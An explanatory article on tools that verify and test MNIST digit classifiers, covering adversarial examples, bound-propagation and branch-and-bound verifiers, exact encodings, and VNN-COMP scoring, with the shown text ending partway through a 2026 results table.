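# Testing neural network analysis tools on MNIST-scale classifiers, and what the results show about safety

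## What tools check neural networks, and why are they tried on handwritten digits?

A neural network is a program that computes with numerical settings learned from examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules a person wrote. Reading the settings seldom reveals how the network will behave on a new input, so researchers build validation tools, which check a trained network's behaviour by mathematical proof or by testing. Many papers try these tools on small classifiers of handwritten digits from MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images in ten classes, and some use only these classifiers. The same papers often begin by discussing self-driving cars or medical diagnosis, but how much results on digits reveal about such applications is an open question.

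### ReLU classifiers

An MNIST image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, which can be written as a list of 784 numbers. Tool builders usually scale each number to lie between 0 and 1. A classifier turns the list into ten scores, one for each digit, and its answer is the digit with the highest score.

Between the pixels and the scores sit the hidden layers. Each neuron in a hidden layer computes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer before, adds a constant, and passes the result z through an activation function. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, z). Negative sums become zero and positive sums pass through unchanged. For a whole layer at once:

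hᵢ = max(0, Wᵢhᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here h₀ is the image, Wᵢ holds the weights of layer i and bᵢ holds its constants. The last layer leaves out the max and outputs the ten scores. In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every number from the layer before. A convolutional layer instead applies one small set of weights at each position across the image, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere.

Nobody can prove that a digit classifier reads digits correctly. Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* that such a proof needs a mathematical definition of the task, and people use neural networks for image recognition precisely because they cannot write one down. They can, however, define narrower properties that any decent classifier should have. The most studied is robustness, which requires that a small change to the input not change the answer. Checking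 robustness doesn't require a definition of a seven, only the assumption that a seven with slightly altered pixels is still a seven.

### Adversarial examples

Interest in robustness grew out of a discovery that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues made partly on MNIST and reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took images that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel in its valid range. For every network and image they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. They called the changed images adversarial examples.

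One of the digit networks tested had two hidden layers of 200 neurons and misread only 1.54% of the test digits. Distortions designed to fool this network, averaging 0.065 per pixel, reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero. Larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1, caused no errors. Even when noise made the digits hard for a person to read, about half were still classified correctly. Random changes are therefore a poor way to find these failures, because the inputs that cause them occupy small pockets that random sampling rarely hits.

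A search that took much less computation soon followed. Training already uses a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and the gradient of that loss. The gradient with respect to the pixels shows whether brightening or darkening each one would raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount ε, in one step, in whichever direction raises the loss. The paper attributed the weakness to how close to linear these networks are. In a weighted sum over 784 pixels, 784 small changes that all push the sum the same way add up to a large change.

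The standard attack today, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats that step many times with a smaller stride:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

L is the loss, y the correct label and α the step size. The projection Π moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the usual attack settings for MNIST, with ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01 from a random starting point. The paper's ordinary digit network correctly classified 99.2% of unaltered test images and 6.4% of images altered by the one-step attack.

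They then trained a network of the same design on attacks generated by PGD. It scored 95.6% against the one-step attack, 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps, and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. The network was the same in all three tests, so the drop came from the extra effort put into the attack. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on robustness, and an attack with more steps or restarts may lower it again.

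### Local robustness

The property that most tools check on digits makes this exact. Take an image x₀ whose correct class is k, and write sⱼ(x) for the score that the network gives to class j. The network is locally robust at x₀ with perturbation radius ε if

sₖ(x) > sⱼ(x) for every other class j and every image x with ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε.

The double bars with the infinity sign denote the max norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel. The condition allows all 784 pixels to change at once, each by up to ε. An image that meets the condition is a counterexample if another class scores at least as high as the original class.

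The size of ε matters a great deal. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, which leaves a classifier no way to tell the images apart. Verification papers often use much smaller radii than the 0.3 of the attack literature. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025), for example, searches radii between 0 and 16/255, or about 0.06.

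The definition of k can also change how many images count as robust. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, define k as the label the network gives to x₀, so an image can count as robust even if the network misclassifies it. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels*, found that the tool Neurify reported all 100 images as robust for a network that classified only 98 of them correctly. Defining k as the correct class is stricter and more useful for safety.

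### The families of tool

Validation tools fall into four broad families, which differ in what they take in and what they give out.

| Family | Takes in | Gives out |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A network, a property such as local robustness, and a time limit | A proof, a counterexample, or no answer |
| Coverage criterion | A network and a set of test inputs | A score for how much of the network's internal behaviour the inputs exercised |
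| Test generator | One network or several, usually with some starting images | New inputs on which a network fails |
| Monitor | A network in use, a record of its normal behaviour, and the current input | An alarm, or none |

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it settles every instance given enough time. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit.

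Coverage criteria adapt an idea from ordinary software testing, where engineers record which lines of code their tests have run. The simplest version for networks, neuron coverage, counts the neurons that at least one test input has switched on. Such a criterion can guide a search for new inputs, though it finds no errors by itself. *Latent Space Class Dispersion* (2025), a study of test data quality, uses 14,129 additional digit images generated using neuron coverage, along with sets of similar size for two finer criteria. *FuzzInsight* (2026) examines how to configure coverage-guided fuzzing, in which a program keeps altering inputs and uses coverage to decide which alterations to pursue.

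PGD is a test generator, though its inventors thought of it as an attack. Other generators look for different kinds of failure. *DiffGAN* (2024) takes two classifiers and produces images on which they disagree. One of its MNIST pairs consisted of networks with 99.09% and 99.55% accuracy, which differed mainly in how far the training images had been shifted, zoomed and rotated. Test accuracy barely distinguishes two such networks, but an engineer can use the generated images to see where their predictions differ.

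Monitors are used after the other tools have finished, while the network is running. They check inputs or internal activity and raise an alarm when something looks unlike the training data. They can raise an alarm when the network is right and miss cases where it is wrong.

### What a test can settle and what a proof can settle

One counterexample disproves local robustness, and anyone can confirm it by running the network on that image. A passed test rules out a counterexample only at the image tested. If each pixel may change by one grey level out of 255, which nobody would notice, a single digit has more than 10²³⁶ permitted versions. Zhang and colleagues explain that tests and attacks check one input at a time and so can never cover the whole set, whereas a verifier divides the set into finitely many parts and reasons about each part as a whole. Mądry and colleagues, who built the strongest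 attack of their day, conceded that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst example.

Only a proof can rule out failures, and only within the stated set of inputs. Sliding a digit one pixel to the left typically changes the pixels along its edges by far more than 0.3, so a proof at that radius does not cover the shifted digit. Proofs also take a lot of computation. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that testing takes less and can handle large networks, but gives no guarantee.

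Many attempts to prove a network robust end without an answer. Ren and colleagues ran the verifier α,β-CROWN, a winner of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), on 100 instances of a digit network with 1,024 ReLUs, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. It proved 51, found counterexamples for two, and left 47 undecided. Oliva, a tool that searches for counterexamples first, found ten on the same instances. If both tools are sound, the network fails on at least eight of the 47 undecided instances. A timeout is therefore not even weak evidence of robustness.

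### Where MNIST came from

The digits come from handwriting samples that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected in the early 1990s. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how they became the MNIST ("modified NIST") dataset. NIST's training digits came from about 2,000 Census Bureau employees and its test digits from 500 high school students, whose writing was considerably harder to read. Chris Burges, Corinna Cortes and Yann LeCun mixed the two sources so that the training and test sets would resemble each other. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels and centred it in a frame of 28 by 28 by its centre of gravity.

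This gave them 60,000 training images and 60,000 test images. They cut the test set to 10,000, possibly because computers of the time processed the full set too slowly. The other 50,000 were lost until Yadav and Bottou rebuilt them from the NIST originals.

The reconstruction also showed that students wrote the digits in the first 5,001 test images, while the remaining 4,999 come from only 48 Census employees and are much cleaner. Verifiers are slow, so researchers often check only the start of the test set. Wan and colleagues used the first 100 images, so all their digits came from the harder half.

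### Why tool builders chose it

Hardt and Recht note in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) that MNIST's makers created it for comparing methods and offered it to people who wanted to spend little effort preparing data. They add that humans recognise essentially all of the digits. A tool builder can therefore look at a counterexample and judge at once whether the network or the image is at fault.

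Handwritten digits are probably used mainly because a small digit classifier trains in minutes, which leaves more time for checking it. Checking can be very slow. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the CORA verifier team warns that a single instance can take several days. Wan and colleagues allowed three hours for each run over 100 images. The complete verifier MipVerify finished their largest network, with 500 neurons, within that limit only at the smallest of six radii.

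Shared networks also make results comparable. Wan and colleagues took their networks from the papers that introduced two earlier tools, Neurify and DeepZ. Zhang and colleagues in July 2025 and Ren and colleagues in July 2026 used the same two digit networks, so a reader can compare the newer tool with the older one. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists MNIST among four standard benchmarks in verification, along with small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and an aircraft taxiing task (TaxiNet).

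People who build classifiers have largely moved on from MNIST. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats it as a sanity check, since even simple models pass 95% accuracy and the dataset no longer separates strong models from weak ones. MNIST can still be hard for verifiers, because they have to prove something about every image near a given digit. The difficulty of that proof has little to do with how legible the digit is. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) says it depends mainly on "the number of activations acting non-linearly", meaning how many ReLUs could be either on or off within the permitted set of images.

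The networks are small by current standards. Zhang and Ren used two, with two and four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, written 2×256 and 4×256. The smaller has 512 ReLUs and about 269,000 weights and constants, and the larger has 1,024 and about 401,000. Wan and colleagues used 2×24, 2×100 and 5×100 networks. A benchmark in VNN-COMP 2025 has seven layers of 250 neurons, and the networks in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* range from two layers of ten neurons to a seven-layer convolutional network. Testing studies tend to use convolutional networks, such as the LeNet-5 design in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, because running a network on one image takes little computation however large the network is.

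### From digits to deployed systems

Wan and colleagues motivate their work with a fatal crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky, but their experiments use 100 handwritten digits. Drawing conclusions about the car from results on digits requires two inferences, and both need examining.

The first claim is that a tool which works on a small network will work on a large one. A verifier that cannot decide 47 of 100 instances on a network with 1,024 ReLUs gives some reason to doubt this, although better algorithms or networks trained to be easy to verify might improve that result. The second claim is that a good score from the tool means a safer system, which would need support even if verifiers could handle networks of any size. Nobody had tampered with the pixels in the Tesla's camera image, and a proof of local robustness covers an image like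 that only if every pixel is within ε of the corresponding pixel in an image someone had already chosen to check.

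## How does a verifier prove that small changes cannot fool a digit classifier?

A verifier cannot try every permitted image, so it calculates a lower limit on the difference between the correct class's score and each wrong class's score across the whole permitted set. If all these limits are above zero, the classifier labels every permitted image correctly. The hard part is getting limits close enough to the true minimums to be useful, and a network with two inputs shows why.

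### A network small enough to check by hand

Let two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each take any value from −1 to 1. They play the part of pixels, and the square they fill plays the part of the images within ε of a chosen digit. The centre of the square, x₀, is (0, 0), and ε is 1. Two hidden neurons add and subtract the inputs, and a ReLU follows each:

z₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₁ = max(0, z₁)

z₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₂ = max(0, z₂)

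The output is a margin, meaning the correct class's score minus the score of one other class:

m = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The verifier must prove that m is positive everywhere on the square. This is true because the lowest value of m there is 0.5, which occurs along the whole edge x₁ = 1. A digit classifier has nine such margins, one for each wrong class, and a verifier must prove that all nine are positive.

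### Interval bounds

Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, computes lower and upper bounds on each value in the network, layer by layer. On the square, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2. The ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2. Subtracting both upper bounds from 2.5 gives m ≥ −1.5.

This bound is correct but too loose to determine the sign of m. The method loses precision in the final subtraction. h₁ reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where h₂ is 0, and h₂ reaches 2 only at (1, −1), where h₁ is 0. Intervals do not record which inputs produced a value, so the method combines two worst cases that cannot happen together.

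The same rule works for a neuron with any number of inputs. The verifier calculates the lowest value of a weighted sum from the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight. The result is exact in the first hidden layer of a digit classifier because every pixel varies independently. From the second layer on, the incoming values depend on the same pixels, so the bounds usually get looser with each layer.

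### Linear bounds and zonotopes

A tighter method keeps formulas in place of numbers, so that shared inputs can cancel. The obstacle is the ReLU, whose graph bends at zero. If z can range from l, below zero, to u, above zero, the straight line joining the two ends of the graph never falls below it:

h ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so h ≤ (z + 2)/2 for both neurons. Putting these lines into the margin gives

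m ≥ 2.5 − (z₁ + 2)/2 − (z₂ + 2)/2 = 0.5 − (z₁ + z₂)/2 = 0.5 − x₁

The x₂ terms cancel, and the right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 1, so m ≥ −0.5. This bound recovers half of the precision lost by using intervals, but it still isn't enough for a proof.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, turned this substitution into a general method called CROWN. It starts from the margin, which is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs, and works backwards. A neuron with a negative weight lowers the margin most when its output is high, so CROWN replaces it with the upper line. A neuron with a positive weight needs a line below the ReLU, and any line h ≥ αz with α between 0 and 1 will do. The margin is now bounded by a weighted sum over the layer before, and the procedure repeats until only pixels remain:

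m ≥ a₁x₁ + … + a₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + c

The lowest value of such a sum within ε of the image x₀ is its value at x₀ minus ε(|a₁| + … + |a₇₈₄|). In the example, a = (−1, 0) and c = 0.5, so the lowest value is again 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

The upper line depends on l and u, so a verifier needs bounds on every hidden neuron before it can bound the margin. It can get them by running the same procedure on each layer in turn. Even so, Zhang and colleagues bounded a network of over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

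Zonotopes also keep track of shared inputs, but they work forwards. A zonotope describes each value in the network as a fixed centre plus multiples of unknowns that range from −1 to 1. In the example x₁ and x₂ are already such unknowns, and each ReLU adds a new one to cover the gap between its graph and a straight line:

h₁ = z₁/2 + 1/2 + e₁/2

h₂ = z₂/2 + 1/2 + e₂/2

The margin becomes 1.5 − x₁ − e₁/2 − e₂/2, which lies between −0.5 and 3.5. The lower limit matches the linear bound. The upper limit is looser than the 2.5 that intervals give, because this zonotope bounds the ReLU between two parallel lines, z/2 and z/2 + 1, and the lower line goes below zero. CROWN can choose the slopes of its two lines separately, which improved the proved radii by up to 26% over Fast-Lin, an earlier method that keeps the lines parallel.

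Albarghouthi classes intervals, zonotopes and linear bounds as approximate verification. A verifier that uses only these methods is incomplete, because a negative bound leaves open whether a counterexample exists. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed the exact distance to the nearest counterexample for small MNIST networks and compared it with the radius that approximate methods of the time could prove free of counterexamples. Under the max norm, the best proved radius was less than half the true distance.

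### Branch and bound

Bounding a ReLU with straight lines loses accuracy only when the ReLU could be either on or off across the inputs being checked. Branch and bound removes this error by analyzing the two cases separately.

Split the square on the sign of z₁. Where z₁ ≤ 0, h₁ is 0 and the margin is 2.5 − h₂. Since h₂ is at most 2, m ≥ 0.5, and this half needs no more work. Where z₁ ≥ 0, h₁ is exactly x₁ + x₂, but h₂ still needs its line:

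m ≥ 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2 = 1.5 − 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂

At (1, 1) the right-hand side is −0.5, so the verifier must split this half again, on the sign of z₂. Where z₂ ≤ 0, the margin is 2.5 − x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.5. Where z₂ ≥ 0, it is 2.5 − (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2.5 − 2x₁, which is also at least 0.5. The three finished pieces, called the leaves of the search tree, cover the whole square and prove that m is at least 0.5, its true minimum.

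If the constant is 1.5 instead of 2.5, the margin on the piece where both ReLUs are on is 1.5 − 2x₁, which is −0.5 at x₁ = 1. The calculation on this piece doesn't approximate either ReLU with a straight line, so the negative value is the network's real output. For instance, at (1, 0), h₁ and h₂ are both 1 and m is −0.5, so (1, 0) is a counterexample.

Branch and bound is complete because it can keep splitting until every ReLU is fixed as on or off. The network is then linear on each piece, and a verifier can find the exact minimum if it includes the conditions added by the splits. CROWN leaves these conditions out and minimises over the whole square. Suppose both ReLUs are off, and a later layer of a deeper network needs an upper limit on x₁. Over the square the limit is 1, but the split conditions z₁ ≤ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 sum to 2x₁ ≤ 0, so the true limit is 0.

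Earlier verifiers passed each piece to a linear programming solver, which handles such conditions properly but slowly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, built the conditions into the bound itself by giving each one a multiplier β of zero or more:

x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁z₁ − β₂z₂

This holds because neither z₁ nor z₂ is positive on the piece, so the added terms can only raise the right-hand side. With both multipliers at ½, the right-hand side is 0, which is the actual limit. β-CROWN optimizes the multipliers by gradient steps, much as training optimizes weights. Any non-negative multipliers give a valid bound, so the optimization can stop at any time. Wang and colleagues measured β-CROWN running up to a thousand times as fast as branch and bound with linear programming.

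### Stable and unstable ReLUs

A ReLU is stable if its input cannot change sign within the permitted set. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on that input, the ReLU is always on when l ≥ 0 and always off when u ≤ 0. Otherwise it is unstable, and only unstable ReLUs need bounding lines or case splits.

Both ReLUs in the example are unstable on the full square. If the permitted set shrinks to the points within 0.1 of (0.8, 0), z₁ and z₂ both lie between 0.6 and 1, so both ReLUs are always on. The margin then equals 2.5 − 2x₁, and the verifier can compute its exact minimum, 0.7, without splitting. Robustness is easier to prove for small radii mainly because fewer ReLUs are unstable.

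A network with n unstable ReLUs can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of on and off. The example has four combinations, but three leaves were enough because the piece with z₁ ≤ 0 covered two of them. A hundred unstable ReLUs allow about 10³⁰ combinations, so a verifier depends on closing pieces early, and the choice of which ReLU to split matters. Wang and colleagues tried two rules for this choice. BaBSR estimates how much each split would raise the bound and picks the ReLU with the largest estimate. Filtered smart branching computes actual bounds for a few of the best candidates before choosing.

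### Exact encodings

Instead of running their own search, several early verifiers translated the whole question into conditions for an existing solver.

A mixed-integer program is a set of linear conditions in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng and colleagues give each unstable ReLU a variable a, which is 1 when the ReLU is on and 0 when it is off, and four conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l(1 − a)

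If a = 0, h ≤ u·a becomes h ≤ 0, and since h ≥ 0, h must be 0. If a = 1, h ≤ z − l(1 − a) becomes h ≤ z, and since h ≥ z, h must equal z. In the example, a solver that minimises 2.5 − h₁ − h₂ under these conditions returns 0.5.

Mixed-integer solvers usually begin by letting the variable a take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, adding the constraints h ≤ 2a and h ≤ z + 2 − 2a gives h ≤ (z + 2)/2. This is the same upper line as before, so the solver's first answer is −0.5. The solver then branches on a, which amounts to branching on the sign of z.

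A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver checks whether any values can meet a set of conditions all at once. The verifier gives it the conditions that define a counterexample. In the example, a counterexample is a point of the square with h₁ + h₂ ≥ 2.5. If no values meet the conditions, the property holds. A general SMT solver treats each ReLU as a choice between two cases, and Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that it may have to work through all 2ⁿ combinations for n ReLUs.

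Reluplex puts the choice off. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear conditions, which starts from values that break some of the conditions and repairs them one after another. Reluplex also lets h differ from max(0, z) for a while, and repairs that too. Take the version of the example with 1.5, where a counterexample needs h₁ + h₂ ≥ 1.5. In simplified form, a run might go like this:

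1. Start with every value at 0, and raise h₁ to 1.5 to meet the target.
2. Raise z₁ to 1.5 so that it agrees with h₁.
3. Move the inputs to (1, 0.5), so that x₁ + x₂ is 1.5.
4. Since x₁ − x₂ is now 0.5, raise z₂ and h₂ to 0.5.

Every condition now holds, so (1, 0.5) is a counterexample, found without any splits. In the experiments, Reluplex split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each, not on MNIST. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 hidden neurons. Each solver had four hours for each of eight simple queries. Reluplex answered all eight, taking at most 93 seconds on each. The commercial solver Gurobi answered three, and none of the four general SMT solvers answered more than two. Reluplex often had to consider the active and inactive cases separately for only about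 a tenth of the ReLUs, because the tighter bounds that followed determined which case applied to the rest.

### Why no known method is fast on every network

The Reluplex paper also argued that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as it can check a counterexample by running the network. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and a fast method for solving it would give fast methods for every other problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

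The argument turns a famous NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT starts from a list of clauses, each offering three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. Give each variable an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and let q₁, q₂ and q₃ be 1 for each alternative that holds and 0 for each that does not. One ReLU can then test a clause:

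y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

Each clause's result is 1 if at least one of its alternatives holds and 0 otherwise. The network adds up the results for all n clauses. Its output can reach n exactly when some choice of variable values satisfies every clause, so a fast verifier would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, accepted the conclusion but found two gaps in the proof by Katz and colleagues. The first concerns the inputs, which can take any value between 0 and 1. The proof was meant to keep them close to 0 or 1 by requiring max(0, δ − x) + max(0, x − 1 + δ) to lie between 0 and δ, for some small δ. But at x = 0.5 both terms are 0, so 0.5 also satisfies the requirement. Requiring the sum to equal δ would work, because x must then be exactly 0 or 1. The second gap is that Katz and colleagues did not show that a counterexample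 can be written down in a reasonable number of digits.

Sälzer and Lange repaired both parts of the NP-completeness proof. To show that the problem is in NP, they check a list of which ReLUs are on, whereas the original proof checked a counterexample. Once the list is fixed, the problem becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly. The hard part is finding the right on-off pattern, which branch and bound searches for. They also showed that the problem stays NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output, so making a network shallow does not remove the difficulty.

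NP-completeness describes the worst case, and digit classifiers are not trained to encode logic problems. Experiments are needed to show how hard they are to verify in practice.

### Early results on MNIST

Tjeng and colleagues were the first to compute the exact share of test digits on which small changes, measured by the max norm, can fool a classifier. Their tool, MipVerify, uses the mixed-integer encoding. One of their networks, trained to make proofs easier, has two convolutional layers, a fully connected layer of 100 neurons and 4,804 ReLUs in all. It misclassified 1.89% of the unaltered test images. At ε = 0.1, MipVerify found that 4.38% of the 10,000 test images were either already misclassified or could be altered so that they were. It proved the network locally robust on the rest, which gives a certified accuracy of 95.62%.

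Before this exact result, researchers knew only a range for the share of test images that were vulnerable to small changes. The PGD attack succeeded on 4.11% of the images, and the best earlier proof method showed that at most 5.82% were vulnerable. That left 171 images unresolved, and the exact result showed that 27 of them could be fooled. Verifying the whole test set took about ten hours on eight processors.

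The calculation also succeeded for three more networks of the same design, each trained for a larger radius.

| ε | Misread unaltered | PGD succeeds | Exact share that fails | Earlier proved upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

PGD missed 0.27% of the test images at ε = 0.1 and almost 10% at ε = 0.4, so an attack at a large radius can make a network look much more robust than it is.

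A network's size was a poor guide to how hard it was to verify. The 4,804-ReLU network for ε = 0.1 had about 121 unstable ReLUs per image, which in principle allows more than 10³⁶ on-off combinations. But the solver explored fewer than two nodes of its search tree per image on average, and none for at least half the images. Verification took 3.5 seconds per image, including the time spent on bounds.

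A network with the same design, trained on PGD attacks, had 546 unstable ReLUs. MipVerify took 136 seconds per image and could only place the network's failure rate between 4.21% and 7.21%. The hardest network to verify in the comparison had just 500 ReLUs, but 298 of them were unstable. MipVerify took 312 seconds per image on average and placed that network's failure rate between 14.36% and 30.81%.

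Much of the speed came from work before the search began. MipVerify first bounds each ReLU with intervals, then uses slower linear programming only on those that still look unstable. It also computes the bounds separately for the small set of inputs around each image. When Tjeng and colleagues instead used bounds valid for every possible image, the average time rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds, and the average number of search nodes rose from about 2 to 650.

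### How a leading verifier combines the steps

Verifiers in 2026 still rely on these methods. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) includes descriptions of thirteen tools. One, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic. It searches for a counterexample with PGD, then tries CROWN and then α-CROWN, which adjusts the slopes α of the lower lines by gradient steps to raise the bound. If the bound is still negative, SuperSimple stops without a proof.

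The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, adds a search when α-CROWN's bound is not good enough. It splits unstable ReLUs and uses β-CROWN to account for the conditions the splits create. For smaller networks, it can also pass the mixed-integer encoding to a solver, with α-CROWN supplying l and u for each ReLU. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) uses this tool to verify MNIST classifiers.

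Much of alpha-beta-CROWN's advantage over the early verifiers comes from hardware. Bound propagation runs well on graphics processors, whereas linear programming solvers are hard to run in parallel. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tool can process tens of thousands of pieces at the same time. A loose bound that takes almost no time to compute is then often more useful than a tight one that is slow to compute, because another split can tighten the loose bound.

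Two newer techniques in α,β-CROWN reduce the number of pieces. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2025) describes one that reuses the results from finished pieces. In the example, the proof for z₁ ≤ 0 means that a counterexample must have the first ReLU on. The proof for z₁ ≥ 0 and z₂ ≤ 0 rules out having the first ReLU on and the second off. That proof would also work without the condition on z₁, because h₁ is at most 2 in any case. The method looks for conditions it can drop in this way, and dropping this one would show that a counterexample must have the second ReLU on as well. It then adds such results as extra conditions on all the pieces still open. On larger networks it can produce hundreds of these extra conditions.

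Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-and-Verify*, shrink the set of inputs that still needs checking. The linear bound m ≥ 0.5 − x₁ is already positive wherever x₁ is below 0.5, so any counterexample must have x₁ ≥ 0.5. On that smaller rectangle z₁ and z₂ lie between −0.5 and 2, the upper line becomes h ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and

m ≥ 2.5 − 0.8(z₁ + z₂) − 0.8 = 1.7 − 1.6x₁ ≥ 0.1

This proves the property without splitting on any ReLU. The bound of 0.1 is looser than the 0.5 from the three leaves, but any positive bound is enough. On some benchmarks, clipping reduced the number of pieces by up to 96%.

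Other tools combine the methods differently. CORA and PyRAT rely on zonotopes. PyRAT splits the input range on small problems and the ReLUs on larger networks, while CORA splits both at once. Splitting inputs works well for an aircraft controller with five inputs, but halving the range of one pixel out of 784 barely tightens the bounds. NeuralSAT uses a search method from SMT solvers, and when it finds that a combination of ReLU states is impossible, it records the conflict to avoid trying that combination again.

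Even if a tool has closed thousands of pieces when its time runs out, one open piece is enough to leave the instance undecided.

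## How are verifiers compared, and does MNIST still separate them?

Researchers compare verifiers mainly by counting how many instances each one settles before time runs out. Even verifiers that never make mistakes can differ in this count. The outcome depends on who picks the instances and how they add up the results. The field's main comparison is VNN-COMP.

### The rules of VNN-COMP

A benchmark in VNN-COMP is a set of related instances, such as one digit classifier and 100 images to check. The benchmark's proposer sets a time limit for each instance, and the limits should total at most six hours. That allows six instances of an hour each, or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes each.

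The organisers run all the tools themselves, on rented Amazon machines that cost the same. In 2026 each team could choose a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor, or one of two machines with fewer cores and a graphics processor. Ten of the thirteen tools ran on the same type of machine, which has 32 cores and a graphics processor. Tools take about one to eleven seconds to start, and the organisers adjust the time limits to allow for this.

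A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for a timeout, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises its expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. Answering faster within the time limit earns no bonus. Nobody knows the right answers to most instances in advance, so when two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it, and the organisers run the network on it to check.

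The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 and every other tool gets its points as a percentage of the best tool's. A negative total counts as zero. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so in 2026 a benchmark with 12 instances counted as much as one with 1,080.

A benchmark enters the regular track, which decides the main ranking, if at least half of the participants vote for it. Benchmarks with fewer votes go into an extended track with its own ranking.

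### A scoring example

Suppose that tools A and B make no mistakes and settle the following numbers of instances:

| Benchmark | Instances | A settles | B settles | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 | 90 | 81 | 100 | 90 |
| Photographs | 50 | 6 | 10 | 60 | 100 |
| Controllers | 10 | 10 | 4 | 100 | 40 |

If participants vote only for the digits and the photographs, B wins 190 to 160, even though A settles 96 instances and B settles 91. B's four extra photographs are worth 40 points, while A's nine extra digits are worth 10. If enough participants also vote for the controllers, A wins 260 to 230.

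A third tool can reverse the order of A and B even if it finishes behind both. If C enters the first two benchmarks and settles all 50 photographs but no digits, A's score for photographs drops to 12 and B's to 20. A then wins with 112 points, ahead of B with 110 and C with 100.

A tool's wrong answers also affect other tools' scores. Without C, if B gives one wrong answer on the photographs as well as its ten right ones, its points there fall from 100 to −50, which counts as zero. A's six right answers there are now the best result and earn 100, so A wins by 200 to 90.

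### The 2026 results

The regular track in 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, so a perfect score was 2400. Ladner and colleagues give these results for the first ten places:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 |
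| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 |
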